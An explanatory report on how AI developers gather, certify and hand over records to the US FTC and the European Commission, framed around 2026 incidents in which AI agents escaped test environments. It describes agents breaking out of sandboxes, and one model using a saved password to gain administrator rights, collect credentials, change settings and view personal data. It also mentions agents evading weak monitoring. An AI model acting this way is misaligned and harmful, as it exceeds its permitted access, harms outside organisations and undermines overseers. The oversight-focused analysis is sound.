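# How AI developers produce and certify records for regulators, including records held by contractors and cloud providers

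## What happens when a regulator asks an AI developer for its records?

Regulators in the United States and the European Union can compel an AI developer (a company that trains an AI model and offers it to others) to hand over internal records of testing, incidents and training. As of early December 2026, both are using that power on OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, each firm disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) had escaped a test environment and got into other organisations' computers. On 14 October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, sent each firm a demand of more than 50 pages, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The FTC had announced no action against either firm by 4 November, according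 to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose AI models (models able to do many different tasks, such as large language models), sent both firms written questions about the incidents in the autumn. It is now assessing the replies and may open formal proceedings in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

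Regulators ask for records because much of the relevant activity happens inside the company. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface before release, which gives them little view of how a developer runs and supervises its models internally. When a test goes wrong on the developer's own machines, the company's files are often the only account of it.

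### From informal talks to a court order

A request for records is compulsory if the recipient has a legal duty to answer it. The main types of request range roughly from voluntary to binding.

| Instrument | Who issues it | What it asks for | What can follow a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | The Commission's AI Office | Explanations and documents that the developer volunteers | No fine, though a formal request may come next |
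| Request for information (RFI) | European Commission | Documents the AI Act obliges a developer to write, plus other information needed to assess compliance | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| 6(b) order | FTC | A sworn report answering set questions, often for a study of an industry | A lawsuit, and a penalty for each day of default after a 30-day grace period |
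| Civil investigative demand (CID) | FTC; the US Attorney General in antitrust matters | Existing documents, objects, written answers, testimony, or any mix of these | A petition asking a federal court to order compliance |
| Court enforcement | A federal district court, at the FTC's request | Compliance with the earlier demand | Punishment for contempt of court |

Since 2025, the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for general-purpose models, has held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. It uses these first and keeps its formal powers, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, for cases that dialogue does not resolve. Its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have followed that pattern. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account, says Euronews reported that the AI Office sent formal requests after finding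 the documents the two firms had volunteered insufficient.

The maker of a general-purpose model must answer a request for information (RFI). Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the developer "shall supply the information requested". The AI Office can also send a "simple" RFI about certain AI systems, the finished products that developers build on top of models. Answering a simple RFI is voluntary, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains, but a developer that answers with incorrect or misleading information can still be fined.

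In the United States, the FTC's two main instruments are the 6(b) order and the civil investigative demand (CID). A 6(b) order, named after a section of the FTC Act, lets the agency study a market without suspecting anyone in particular. Recipients must still answer, and a company official must swear to the report, as Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026) stresses. A CID is part of an investigation of a possible violation. Press reports, including CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, call the October demands subpoenas, but the FTC (2025) explains in an overview of its powers that its consumer protection staff may use only CIDs, not subpoenas, to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. A CID can require written answers to questions, in addition to the existing documents and testimony that a subpoena can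 reach. The US Attorney General can issue CIDs in antitrust investigations under a separate part of the U.S. Code, and state attorneys general have their own versions.

The table's order is a little misleading about penalties. If a company ignores a CID, the FTC has to go to a federal judge, and the company risks contempt only if it disobeys the judge. Daily penalties for ignoring a 6(b) order can start 30 days after a notice of default, so a 6(b) order is harsher in that respect. The European Commission can fine a developer that ignores an RFI without going to court. It must first send its preliminary findings and hear the developer, and the EU's Court of Justice may later cancel, reduce or increase the fine, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 101*.

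### One demand, from arrival to follow-up

Suppose a developer's AI agents logged in to another company's server without permission during a test in June. The FTC then serves the developer with a civil investigative demand (CID) for all documents about any incident since 1 January in which one of the developer's models entered an outside system without authorisation. Title 15, section 57b-1 of the U.S. Code sets the rules for these demands.

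The demand arrives at the head office by hand or by registered mail. It must state the conduct under investigation and the law that applies, describe each class of documents clearly enough for the company to identify them, and set a return date that leaves reasonable time to collect the documents. It also names a "custodian", which in this statute means the FTC official who receives the material. Lawyers more often use the word for a person or system whose files the company searches.

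By this point the company should already have stopped deleting things. The preservation duty starts once a company expects an investigation or a lawsuit, which can be well before any paper arrives. In the real case an FTC official confirmed the probe on 30 September, as Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported, two weeks before the CIDs went out. The invented developer's lawyers write to staff telling them to keep relevant messages. More urgently, its engineers switch off whatever software erases old test transcripts on a schedule. (A transcript is the stored record of one run or conversation: the input an AI system received, and what it wrote and did.)

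The company's lawyers then negotiate with FTC staff over dates, teams, types of record and the order of delivery, because the request, read literally, could cover every log line from the June test. If the talks fail, the company can petition the Commission to change or cancel the demand. It must file within 20 days of service, or by the return date if that is sooner, unless an FTC investigator allows longer in writing. A petition pauses the deadline only for the disputed parts, and the company must deliver the rest on time. The full Commission rules on the petition, so the first objection goes to the same agency that issued the demand.

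Next the company chooses its custodians, the people and systems whose records it will search. For email and chat, these are people such as the engineer who ran the test, the security staff on call that night, and perhaps the executive who heard about it the next morning. Much of the evidence about the agents is in shared systems, such as the transcript store, the network monitor and the ticket tracker. If the company leaves one of those systems off the list, later steps are unlikely to recover its records, since reviewers see only what the search collects.

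The statute sets no search method. Companies borrow from court discovery, the exchange of evidence before a civil trial, and run keyword searches, database queries or software classifiers over the chosen sources. Reviewers then keep the responsive records, those that fall within the demand, and remove privileged material, which is confidential legal advice and lawyers' preparation for litigation.

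Recall and elusion measure how well a search went. Recall is the share of all responsive records that the search found. Elusion is the share of records set aside as not responsive that were in fact responsive. If 1,000 responsive records exist and the search finds 800, recall is 80%. If the company set aside 100,000 records, including the 200 responsive ones it missed, elusion is only 0.2%, which makes the same search look far better than recall does.

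The company then delivers the records with a certificate. In it, someone who knows the facts of the production swears that the company has handed over every document the demand requires that is in its "possession, custody, or control". Written answers need a similar oath, and if the company objects to a question, it must give its reasons instead of an answer. In Europe, Article 91 requires no sworn certificate. The company's legal representatives or its lawyers supply the information, and the company remains fully responsible if it is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

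Follow-up questions are normal in both the US and Europe. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives twelve days after the October CIDs. Witnesses under a CID testify under oath before a stenographer and may have a lawyer beside them. In Europe, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told reporters that the companies' incident reports had not given the AI Office an overall view, so it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents had happened and which were in Europe (ECO, 2026, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). If written answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself and then require changes to it or its withdrawal from the market (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office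 Actually Have?*).

### What records a developer has, and who holds them

Eight kinds of record come up repeatedly in questions about AI safety. The last column gives the usual position, and contracts can change it.

| Record | What it shows | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | Which tests someone ran on a model, the scores, and the conclusions staff drew | The developer; an outside evaluator keeps its own drafts and notes |
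| Raw transcripts | What the model received, wrote and did, step by step | The developer, often on a cloud provider's storage; an evaluator for tests it ran; a customer for its own use of the model |
| Agent logs | Commands, network connections, permissions, and any alerts from monitoring software | The developer; the cloud provider for network and account activity |
| Incident tickets | When staff noticed a problem, how serious they thought it was, and what they did | The developer, sometimes in an outside vendor's software |
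| Training-data inventories | Where the data came from, when, and on what terms | The developer; a data-labelling firm keeps its instructions to workers and their raw labels |
| Model checkpoints | The state of the model at one moment in training, which allows someone to run it again | The developer, usually on its own or a cloud provider's storage |
| Deployment decisions | Who approved a release or internal use, and on what evidence | The developer, in committee papers, minutes and email |
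| Staff chat | What employees knew and said at the time | The developer, through a chat vendor; some of it on employees' own phones |

A regulator often needs several of these records to settle one point. An incident ticket can show when a person learned that an agent had entered an outside system, but only the transcript and the logs can show whether the agent was following an instruction. That question is already in dispute. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own, Infobae reported. Anyone checking his reading would need the same logs.

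### How these records differ from ordinary company files

Most of the records come from machines. A person who writes an email picks a subject line and uses words that colleagues would recognise, and investigators can later ask the writer what it meant. An agent that breaks into a server leaves a series of commands that may not include the words "incident" or "unauthorised". In the invented case, a keyword search would probably find the ticket and the staff chat about the June test, but it might well miss the transcript of the test itself.

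If nobody noticed the break-in, the developer will have no ticket recording it. According to ECO, Virkkunen said that AI companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. In most corporate investigations, by contrast, someone in the company usually knows roughly what happened, and the lawyers can start by asking them. The logs can also have gaps. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe incidents in which weak monitoring let agents evade oversight.

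The next difficulty is the volume of records. According to ECO, more than 700 agents were involved in the OpenAI incident. If each left a transcript of 100,000 words, a figure chosen only for illustration, the transcripts would total 70 million words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,700 hours to read them, which is well over two working years. The outside reviewers of that incident had the same problem. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI, and Charnock and colleagues report that the reviewers had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

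Product logs are also harder to separate from employees' working papers at an AI developer than elsewhere. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use their own models for coding, evaluations and research. A researcher's conversation with a model can therefore be both a work file and a safety record. The FTC has begun to account for such material in its demands. Its 6(b) orders of 28 October, sent to nine companies outside the AI industry, define "document" to include content in tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*.

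The CID statute covers "tangible things" and "documentary material", which it defines with a list of items such as books, memoranda and charts. A checkpoint, which is a file of model weights, does not fit easily into either category. It is also of limited use to a regulator without the computers and software to run it. The AI Act avoids some of this difficulty by giving the Commission a separate power to demand access to a model for evaluation.

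Many of these records sit on other firms' systems. In the United States, a contractor's or cloud provider's copy counts as the developer's own if it is in the developer's "possession, custody, or control". Some courts limit this to records the company has a legal right to obtain (the legal-right test), while others include records it could get in practice by asking (the practical-ability test). A regulator can sometimes avoid the question by going to the other firm directly, since the FTC may send a civil investigative demand (CID) to any person it has reason to believe holds relevant material. Capelouto and Gold reported that the FTC's current investigation already covers METR, and Curi was told in October that demands to third-party AI organisations would follow.

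## What must a developer produce for the US Federal Trade Commission?

No federal statute lists the AI safety records that a developer must give the FTC. The developer must produce whatever a particular demand describes, provided the FTC has authority over the subject. The wording of the October 2026 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic is not public, but two earlier demands about AI products are. The agency published an order on companion chatbots (programs that can act as a friend or confidant) in September 2025, and a demand to OpenAI leaked to the press in July 2023.

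### Where the FTC's power comes from

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Roughly, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it does them substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Neither definition mentions AI safety, but an agent that breaks out of a test can still matter to the FTC, because the developer may have advertised its products as safe while its staff knew otherwise, or because the break-in may have harmed people who could not avoid it. To prove deception, the FTC needs evidence of both what the developer claimed and what it did, which is probably why the October demands cover marketing material as well as incident files.

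The FTC's power to issue a civil investigative demand (CID) comes from 15 U.S.C. § 57b-1. The FTC does not have to show that anyone broke the law, and no judge reviews the demand before it is sent. The main check is that a commissioner must sign it, under a Commission resolution authorising compulsory demands on that subject. The FTC can also serve a CID on a company outside the United States, and the federal district court in Washington, D.C. can enforce it as far as constitutional due process allows, so a foreign developer with American customers may have to comply.

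Section 46(b) of the same title lets the FTC issue 6(b) orders, which require companies to file special reports about their business, conduct, practices and management. When the FTC investigates a suspected unfair or deceptive practice, section 57b-1 requires it to follow the CID procedure even if it is relying on its section 46 powers. The FTC therefore uses 6(b) orders mostly to study industries.

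A company answering a 6(b) order mainly writes a report and attaches supporting documents. A CID can consist of document requests alone, and those cover only documents that already exist. If nobody at the developer wrote down why it released a model, a document request for its reasons will produce nothing, but a written question obliges the developer to find out and explain.

The CID statute does not set a number of days for responding. FTC staff have settled on 45 days for recent 6(b) orders, including the 2025 chatbot order and the personalised pricing orders that the FTC sent to airlines, ride-hailing firms and food delivery firms on 28 October 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's client note *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries* (2026).

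The FTC's procedural rules, in Part 2 of Title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, also require a meeting. The recipient must talk to FTC staff within 14 days of receiving the demand, or before its deadline for asking the Commission to cancel the demand if that comes sooner, unless staff excuse the meeting or allow more time. Most of the narrowing of the demand happens at this meeting. By then, the developer's lawyers need to know roughly which systems hold the records, which is hard if the engineers who run those systems have not yet heard about the demand.

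### The October 2026 demands

The investigation began before the FTC issued its demands. A senior FTC official told Reuters that chairman Andrew Ferguson already had concerns about the companies before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code, and that the hack made the matter more urgent. *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, calls the probe the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents.

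The contents of the demand are known from two accounts. Curi's source, a person familiar with the matter, described requests for documents on security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing and privacy policies, as part of an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company's filing to go public describes a CID seeking material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. The two accounts agree, and a company has good reason to be accurate in a document that investors can sue over. Neither account gives the time period, the definitions or the number of separate requests, which largely determine how much work a demand creates.

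Anthropic's filing also shows the kind of incident records at stake. Almazora reports that four of its models got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error during cybersecurity testing with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. In one session, an early version of a model was attempting a task that could not be solved when it came across a saved password. With that password it gained administrator rights over a system belonging to an outside organisation. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data.

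If the FTC asked for all documents concerning that session, Anthropic would need to produce the transcript, the network logs, the configuration files that left the connection open, its messages with the testing partner, and its notice to the owner of the system. The request would also cover the work behind the filing's statement to investors that Anthropic had found no evidence of its models trying to evade human oversight or coordinate with one another. Someone must have searched transcripts for that evidence, and FTC staff would presumably want to see which transcripts were searched and what method was used.

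Demands for testimony followed on 26 October. An FTC spokesperson told Curi that the demands had gone to Anthropic executives and to individuals at other AI companies, but did not name anyone. Under the CID statute, an FTC investigator questions the witness in private, although CBS News had written earlier that the FTC could make the companies testify before Congress. The questioning takes place in the district where the witness lives, is found or does business, unless the investigator and the witness agree on another place. Only the witness, the witness's lawyer and those taking the testimony may attend.

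A witness's lawyer may give confidential advice on any question, but the witness may refuse to answer only on the basis of a legal right or privilege, such as the right against self-incrimination. Even then, the FTC can seek to compel the answer through a procedure in the federal criminal code that gives the witness immunity in return. The witness may later read and change the transcript, but the investigator notes each change and the reason for it. An executive who told the press in August that an incident was minor would therefore have to explain the basis for that judgement under oath.

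Twelve days after the document requests is very early for testimony, since a company could hardly have produced many documents by then. The FTC has not explained the timing. It may have wanted to reserve dates, or to get the executives' own accounts before the documents arrive. Infobae reported that, as of 4 November, the FTC had not given a date for the testimony or confirmed whether any OpenAI executive had received a demand.

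In October, the Super Intelligence Force, a group that President Trump set up and Ferguson co-chairs, told all AI companies to notify the government of safety incidents immediately. These notices do not answer a CID, but investigators can compare them with a developer's internal tickets, including the date on which staff first knew about an incident. That comparison could reveal late reporting. Infobae cites Ars Technica's finding that both Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed such notices in some cases.

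### What the FTC asked chatbot companies in 2025

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* of September 2025 is an 18-page 6(b) order with 23 numbered items, which the agency calls specifications. The published version is a template with a blank for the company's name. The FTC announced that it had sent the order to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta. The order defines a companion product as any program that uses generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for instance by offering emotional support, professional advice or entertainment, so most general-purpose chatbots would fit.

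The period covered starts on 1 January 2022 and ends when the company has fully complied, so it can include documents that staff write while the company is still answering. Some subjects, including internal rules and research on harm, have no starting date.

A company that built its own model had to identify the data it trained on and explain how it fine-tuned, tested, audited and red-teamed the model (attacked it on purpose to find faults). It had to describe the system prompts and filters that shape the chatbot's replies and hand over its agreements with any outside firm involved. It also had to list every safety measure it considered or tested before release, say whether it adopted each one, and explain why it rejected any. A similar item covers measures after release, including any the company later removed.

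The FTC asked for monthly counts of complaints by topic, and for the complaints themselves with identifying details removed. It also asked for all documents about concerns that employees, agents or contractors had raised about harm from the product, along with the company's analysis of those concerns. For each reply that the company had itself linked to a harm or a common complaint, the company had to give the date, the user's age group, the kind of harm and what it did about it.

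The definitions add a great deal of work. A "negative impact" is any "actual or potential adverse effect" of the product's replies, use or design, so a harm that staff predicted still counts even if it never happened. To "describe in detail" means to write a narrative that covers each material change during the period, with its date and reasons, so a developer that had rewritten its safety policy five times since 2022 could not simply attach the current version.

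"Document" has the widest definition. It covers the complete original with its attachments, all drafts and earlier versions, and any copy that differs, even if only in its metadata (the automatic record of who made a file and when). It also covers copies of anything the document links to, except public websites. Chats, text messages, shared drives, wikis, ticket trackers and code repositories are included, with Slack, Google Drive, Confluence, Jira and GitHub among the examples. So is every device used for company work, including phones that employees own. Under this definition, a launch memo with nine earlier drafts and four linked spreadsheets is at least 14 documents.

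The definition also covers machine-made logs, which the CID statute's own list of documents does not obviously include. The 2025 order adds the broader definitions in the FTC's rules and the federal rules of court procedure, which extend to data in any medium that someone can turn into usable form. Agent logs and transcripts easily fit that description, and a file of model weights might.

### "All documents" and "documents sufficient to show"

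Because "document" is such a broad term, the words in front of it affect how much a developer must produce more than almost anything else in a demand. If the FTC asks for *all documents* about the approval of a release, the developer must look for every email, draft, chat message and meeting note on the subject. If it asks for *documents sufficient to show* who approved the release, a signed approval form may be enough. The developer can answer a "sufficient to show" request by asking the right employee for the right file, but an "all documents" request requires a search, so recall (the share of responsive records the search found) becomes a serious question.

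The FTC used the lighter wording for most of the 2025 order. It asked for "all documents" in three places: the company's rules and standards for the product, the concerns raised by staff and contractors, and the papers the company consulted to prepare its answers. It also requested every complaint on certain topics and every privacy impact assessment, which is a company's written analysis of how a product affects people's personal data.

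The item on staff concerns is probably the hardest to search for. Companies keep policies in known places, but an employee might raise a worry in a chat thread, a code comment, an exit interview or a joke. A contractor who labels data might raise one with a supervisor at another firm. A "sufficient to show" request would have let a company pick its mildest examples, which is presumably why the FTC did not use one here.

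Under the item on consulted papers, if an employee drafting an answer opens an internal review to check a date, that review falls within the order even if no other item covers it. A developer should therefore keep a list of what its drafters read.

The lighter wording can also be more demanding than it looks. The item on pre-deployment assessments calls for documents sufficient to show *all* assessments. The developer does not have to produce every email about each assessment, but it must account for every assessment, which requires a complete list that many developers may not have.

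The order let companies cite answers they had already given to another FTC demand instead of repeating them, and the FTC invited them to propose narrower searches. Companies had to name, within 14 days, anyone else who held information they could not supply themselves.

### Working through one item

Specification 12 covers what a company did to check a product for harm before releasing it. Suppose the recipient is a hypothetical developer with one chatbot, released in 2023 and significantly updated six times since. It would have to gather the following.

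| Part of the item | What the developer gathers | Where it would probably look |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The first release and each update with materially different or better features, capabilities, accuracy or reliability, with dates | Release notes, the list of trained models, deployment tickets |
| Release standards | The policies, test protocols, metrics and thresholds for deciding whether a version was ready, and how staff chose which harms to monitor | Safety policies and their earlier versions, launch checklists, committee minutes |
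| Assessments | Each check for harm before each release, the harms it found, and the main metrics and thresholds | Evaluation reports, red-team reports, test dashboards, outside evaluators' reports |
| Safety measures | Each measure considered or tested for each harm, whether the developer adopted it, the reasons for any rejection, and its effect on users' experience | Design documents, experiment results, code reviews, chat |
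| People | Job titles, expertise and credentials of those mainly involved, and whether they worked for the developer or a third party | Personnel files, contracts with evaluators |
| Approval | The job title and expertise of whoever approved each release | Sign-off forms, minutes, email |
| Age groups | Any material difference in these answers between age groups | Test plans, age-specific tests |

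Every other row depends on the list of versions. Developers change their chatbots constantly, and someone has to decide which changes were material. If the developer counts six updates and the FTC would have counted fifteen, the response would be badly incomplete even if every answer about the six were correct. The developer would benefit from agreeing on the list with FTC staff at the first meeting.

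Assessments raise a similar problem. The FTC defines an assessment as "any detection, measurement, or analysis" of how common or severe a harm is. This clearly covers formal evaluation reports and, on a plain reading, also covers an engineer's quick test of how often the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. The developer would have to ask each team what it ran, and also use its evaluation software to list every test run before each release date.

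A developer that looked for five harms in each of seven versions and considered four measures for each harm would have 140 safety decisions to explain, or about three a day over 45 days. Rejected measures would be the hardest to explain, because people rarely write down why they decided not to do something. If nobody recorded the reason, the lawyers would have to interview whoever made the decision. If that person has left, the order allows the developer to give what information it has and explain why the answer is incomplete.

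Some of the relevant evidence is held outside the safety team. The item covers how the developer evaluated the effect of safety measures on users' experience. This evaluation is often an experiment in which only some users get a new filter, and the growth or product team measures how long each group keeps chatting. If the filter halved harmful replies but users spent 4% less time in the app, and the developer dropped the filter, the FTC would care about that result more than about most evaluation reports. A search limited to the safety team's files might miss it.

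Drafts also matter, despite the "sufficient to show" wording, because the developer must report the harms that it "identified, detected, and evaluated". If a red team recorded a harm in a draft and an editor cut it from the final report, the final report alone is not sufficient to show what the team identified.

Specification 12 would fit the incidents of 2026 poorly because it concerns checks that a company makes before it releases a product. Curi reports that the models in the recent incidents were unreleased, and some of the harm happened during the tests. If a model was not a version of any product, a developer could answer the 2025 specification fully and truthfully without mentioning that the model had broken into another company's server. FTC lawyers would have needed different wording for the October incident requests, and the exact wording could decide whether the requests cover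 a failed internal experiment.

### The demand that leaked in 2023

In an earlier investigation of OpenAI, the FTC sent the company a 20-page civil investigative demand, which the Washington Post published in July 2023. The FTC was examining whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices relating to privacy, data security or risks of harm to consumers, including harm to their reputations. It asked what data OpenAI had trained its models on, how it advertised them, how it assessed risk before a release, and when it had held a model back for safety reasons. It also asked about complaints that ChatGPT had made false or disparaging statements about real people, and requested records of a March 2023 software bug that had let some users see other people's chat titles and payment details.

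The FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI covered much the same subjects as the October 2026 demands: an incident, the safeguards, the marketing and the handling of personal data. But the 2023 incident was an ordinary software bug that OpenAI had already found, fixed and described in public, so its staff knew which records to pull. In 2026 the FTC is asking about the actions of AI agents, and a developer may not know about all of them.

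The FTC's 2023 inquiry into OpenAI does not seem to have led to a lawsuit or settlement, and the agency does not appear to have said publicly whether it closed the inquiry. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration, which include the OpenAI inquiry, so that they would not unduly burden AI innovation.

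## What can the European Commission require a developer to hand over?

The EU's AI Act, unlike the FTC Act, lists records that a developer must write and keep ready for the regulator. The European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose AI model for those records and for any other information it needs to check the developer's compliance. If that information is not enough, it can demand access to the model. Separate powers, new in 2026, cover finished products such as chatbots and let officials inspect a developer's European offices.

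### Article 91, paragraph by paragraph

Article 91(1) of the Act lets the Commission request the documentation that a developer has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information" necessary for assessing compliance. The documentation should already exist, but providing the additional information may require the developer to search its records, compile figures and write explanations.

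Paragraph 2 allows the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission sends a request for information (RFI), but the Commission can send an RFI without one.

Paragraph 3 lets the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, ask the Commission to send an RFI. The panel must give reasons, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's own work.

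Under paragraph 4, a request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information requested, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The article sets no minimum number of days. It also doesn't let a developer petition to narrow or cancel the request, as a company can when the FTC sends it a civil investigative demand. A developer that finds a request too broad has to argue with the officials who sent it, or wait and contest any fine in court.

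Article 91 obliges only the developer or its representative to answer (paragraph 5), so the Commission cannot use it to question an outside evaluator or a cloud provider directly. The FTC can do this with a civil investigative demand (CID).

### Records the developer should already have

Article 53 applies to developers of general-purpose models. Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives loss of control, cyber offence and chemical or biological incidents as examples of the large-scale harm at issue. Two annexes list what the main documents must contain.

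| Source of the duty | Record | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53 and Annex XI, section 1 | Technical documentation for regulators | Intended tasks, release date, architecture and size; training methods and the reasons for key design choices; where the data came from and how staff selected it; computing power and energy used |
| Annex XI, section 2 (systemic risk only) | Additional technical documentation | Evaluation strategies, criteria and results; adversarial testing; changes to the model such as fine-tuning |
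| Article 53 and Annex XII | Information for companies that build on the model | Technical requirements, input and output formats, type and origin of the data |
| Article 53 | Copyright policy and public summary of training content | How the developer complies with EU copyright law; the main sources of its training data |
| Article 55 (systemic risk only) | Records of adversarial tests and serious incidents | How the developer attacked its own model to find faults; what went wrong in each incident, and possible corrective measures |

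Some developers will not have all of this. Article 53 exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from the documentation in Annexes XI and XII, unless they carry systemic risk. Developers of models that reached the EU market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Annex XI mostly requires descriptions. A developer can describe its evaluation strategy and report the scores without attaching any transcripts. An investigator would learn little from this documentation about what an agent did on a particular night.

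The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that sets out ways to comply with Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, X has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed.

Under the safety and security chapter, signatories must write a framework explaining how they assess and limit systemic risk, and then a report on each model for the AI Office. The report must justify the decision to release the model, describe the evaluations and safety measures, and include any reports from outside evaluators. It must also contain at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

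Five samples help a reader judge whether the developer scored a test sensibly, but they are unlikely to reveal a rare event. If an agent broke out in one run in 1,000, five random runs would include a breakout about 0.5% of the time.

Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into products, its evaluations and its safety measures for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, but need not gather these in one place until the AI Office asks. For a serious incident, they record the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. They keep these records for at least five years from the incident or from the date of the record, whichever is later.

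The ten-year period starts at release, so it never starts for a model that the developer tested and then abandoned. If that model broke into someone's server during a test, the five-year rule for serious incidents may be the only rule in the chapter that sets how long the developer must keep the records.

### "Any additional information"

For the invented developer whose agents logged in to another company's server during a test in June, the documents the Act already requires would include its evaluation reports and its incident report. The transcripts, network logs, incident ticket and staff chat would mostly be additional information. Answers that nobody has written yet, such as how many other tests had the same faulty network setting, would also be additional information.

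The main limit is that the information must be necessary for assessing whether the developer complies with the Act. Article 91 does not define "information", set a search method, or use the American phrase "possession, custody or control". If the Commission asks how many incidents occurred, the developer cannot just count its incident tickets, since staff may have missed some incidents. It has to decide how hard to look, because the article does not specify how much searching is enough.

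The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out how developers must deliver records. They must send documents digitally with a qualified electronic signature, a secure type that identifies the signer. They may ask for more time, with reasons, before the deadline passes. The Commission can arrange to receive information in real time through a software interface, which would be better suited to a continuing feed of monitoring data than to a one-off delivery.

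Under the same rules, a file does not count as received if the Commission cannot open it or if it contains malware. This could cause problems after a hacking incident, since the evidence may include attack code that an agent wrote. The Commission must tell the sender about the problem and allow a reasonable time to fix it, but a developer would do better to agree with the Commission beforehand on how to send such files.

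### Access to the model itself

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance if the answers to its requests for information are insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states.

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can ask for access to the source code, the model weights (the numbers that training produces) and the systems that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. Access may include "all levels of access granted to employees", and the regulation's list is not exhaustive. The Commission's decision must specify the technical means and the time limit, and may set minimum speeds so that the tests can run properly.

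An evaluator with employee-level access could, for example, test a version of the model without its usual safety filters, or check whether internal monitoring software detects a simulated breakout. But Article 92 concerns evaluation of the model, so it probably does not entitle officials to browse staff email or old incident tickets. The Commission would send another request for information to get those.

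The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's own use of the model, to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The likely reason is that a developer that could read the test questions might prepare the model for them or learn where the investigation was heading. Without those logs, the developer would have no record of its own of how the evaluators prompted the model, and would depend on the Commission's notes if it later disputed the results.

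The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but experts who know a developer's systems well may know them because the developer recently hired them. The Commission must consider any contract an expert had with the developer in the previous 12 months, and developers may object to an appointment.

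### Powers before formal proceedings, and the time limit

The Commission opens formal proceedings when it is considering a fine. It can send an RFI or evaluate a model without opening them first. It can also order urgent interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.

A developer can see the Commission's file only after it receives preliminary findings, so it may answer several rounds of questions without seeing the evidence against it. By the time it sees the file, the Commission may have compared its answers with press reports, victims' accounts or a competitor's complaint. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply to the findings in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes.

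The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the breach or, for a continuing breach, from the day it ends. The five years restart whenever the Commission sends an RFI, requests model access, invites the developer to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings. The total cannot exceed ten years, excluding any time the case spends before the EU's Court of Justice.

If the invented developer's breach ended on 30 June 2026, the Commission could fine it until 30 June 2031. A request for information on 6 November 2026 would extend that deadline to November 2031, and another in 2030 would extend it to 2035. The final limit would be 30 June 2036. The Code lets signatories delete incident records after five years, so a developer that did so could lose evidence it needed for its defence.

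### The 2026 powers over finished AI systems

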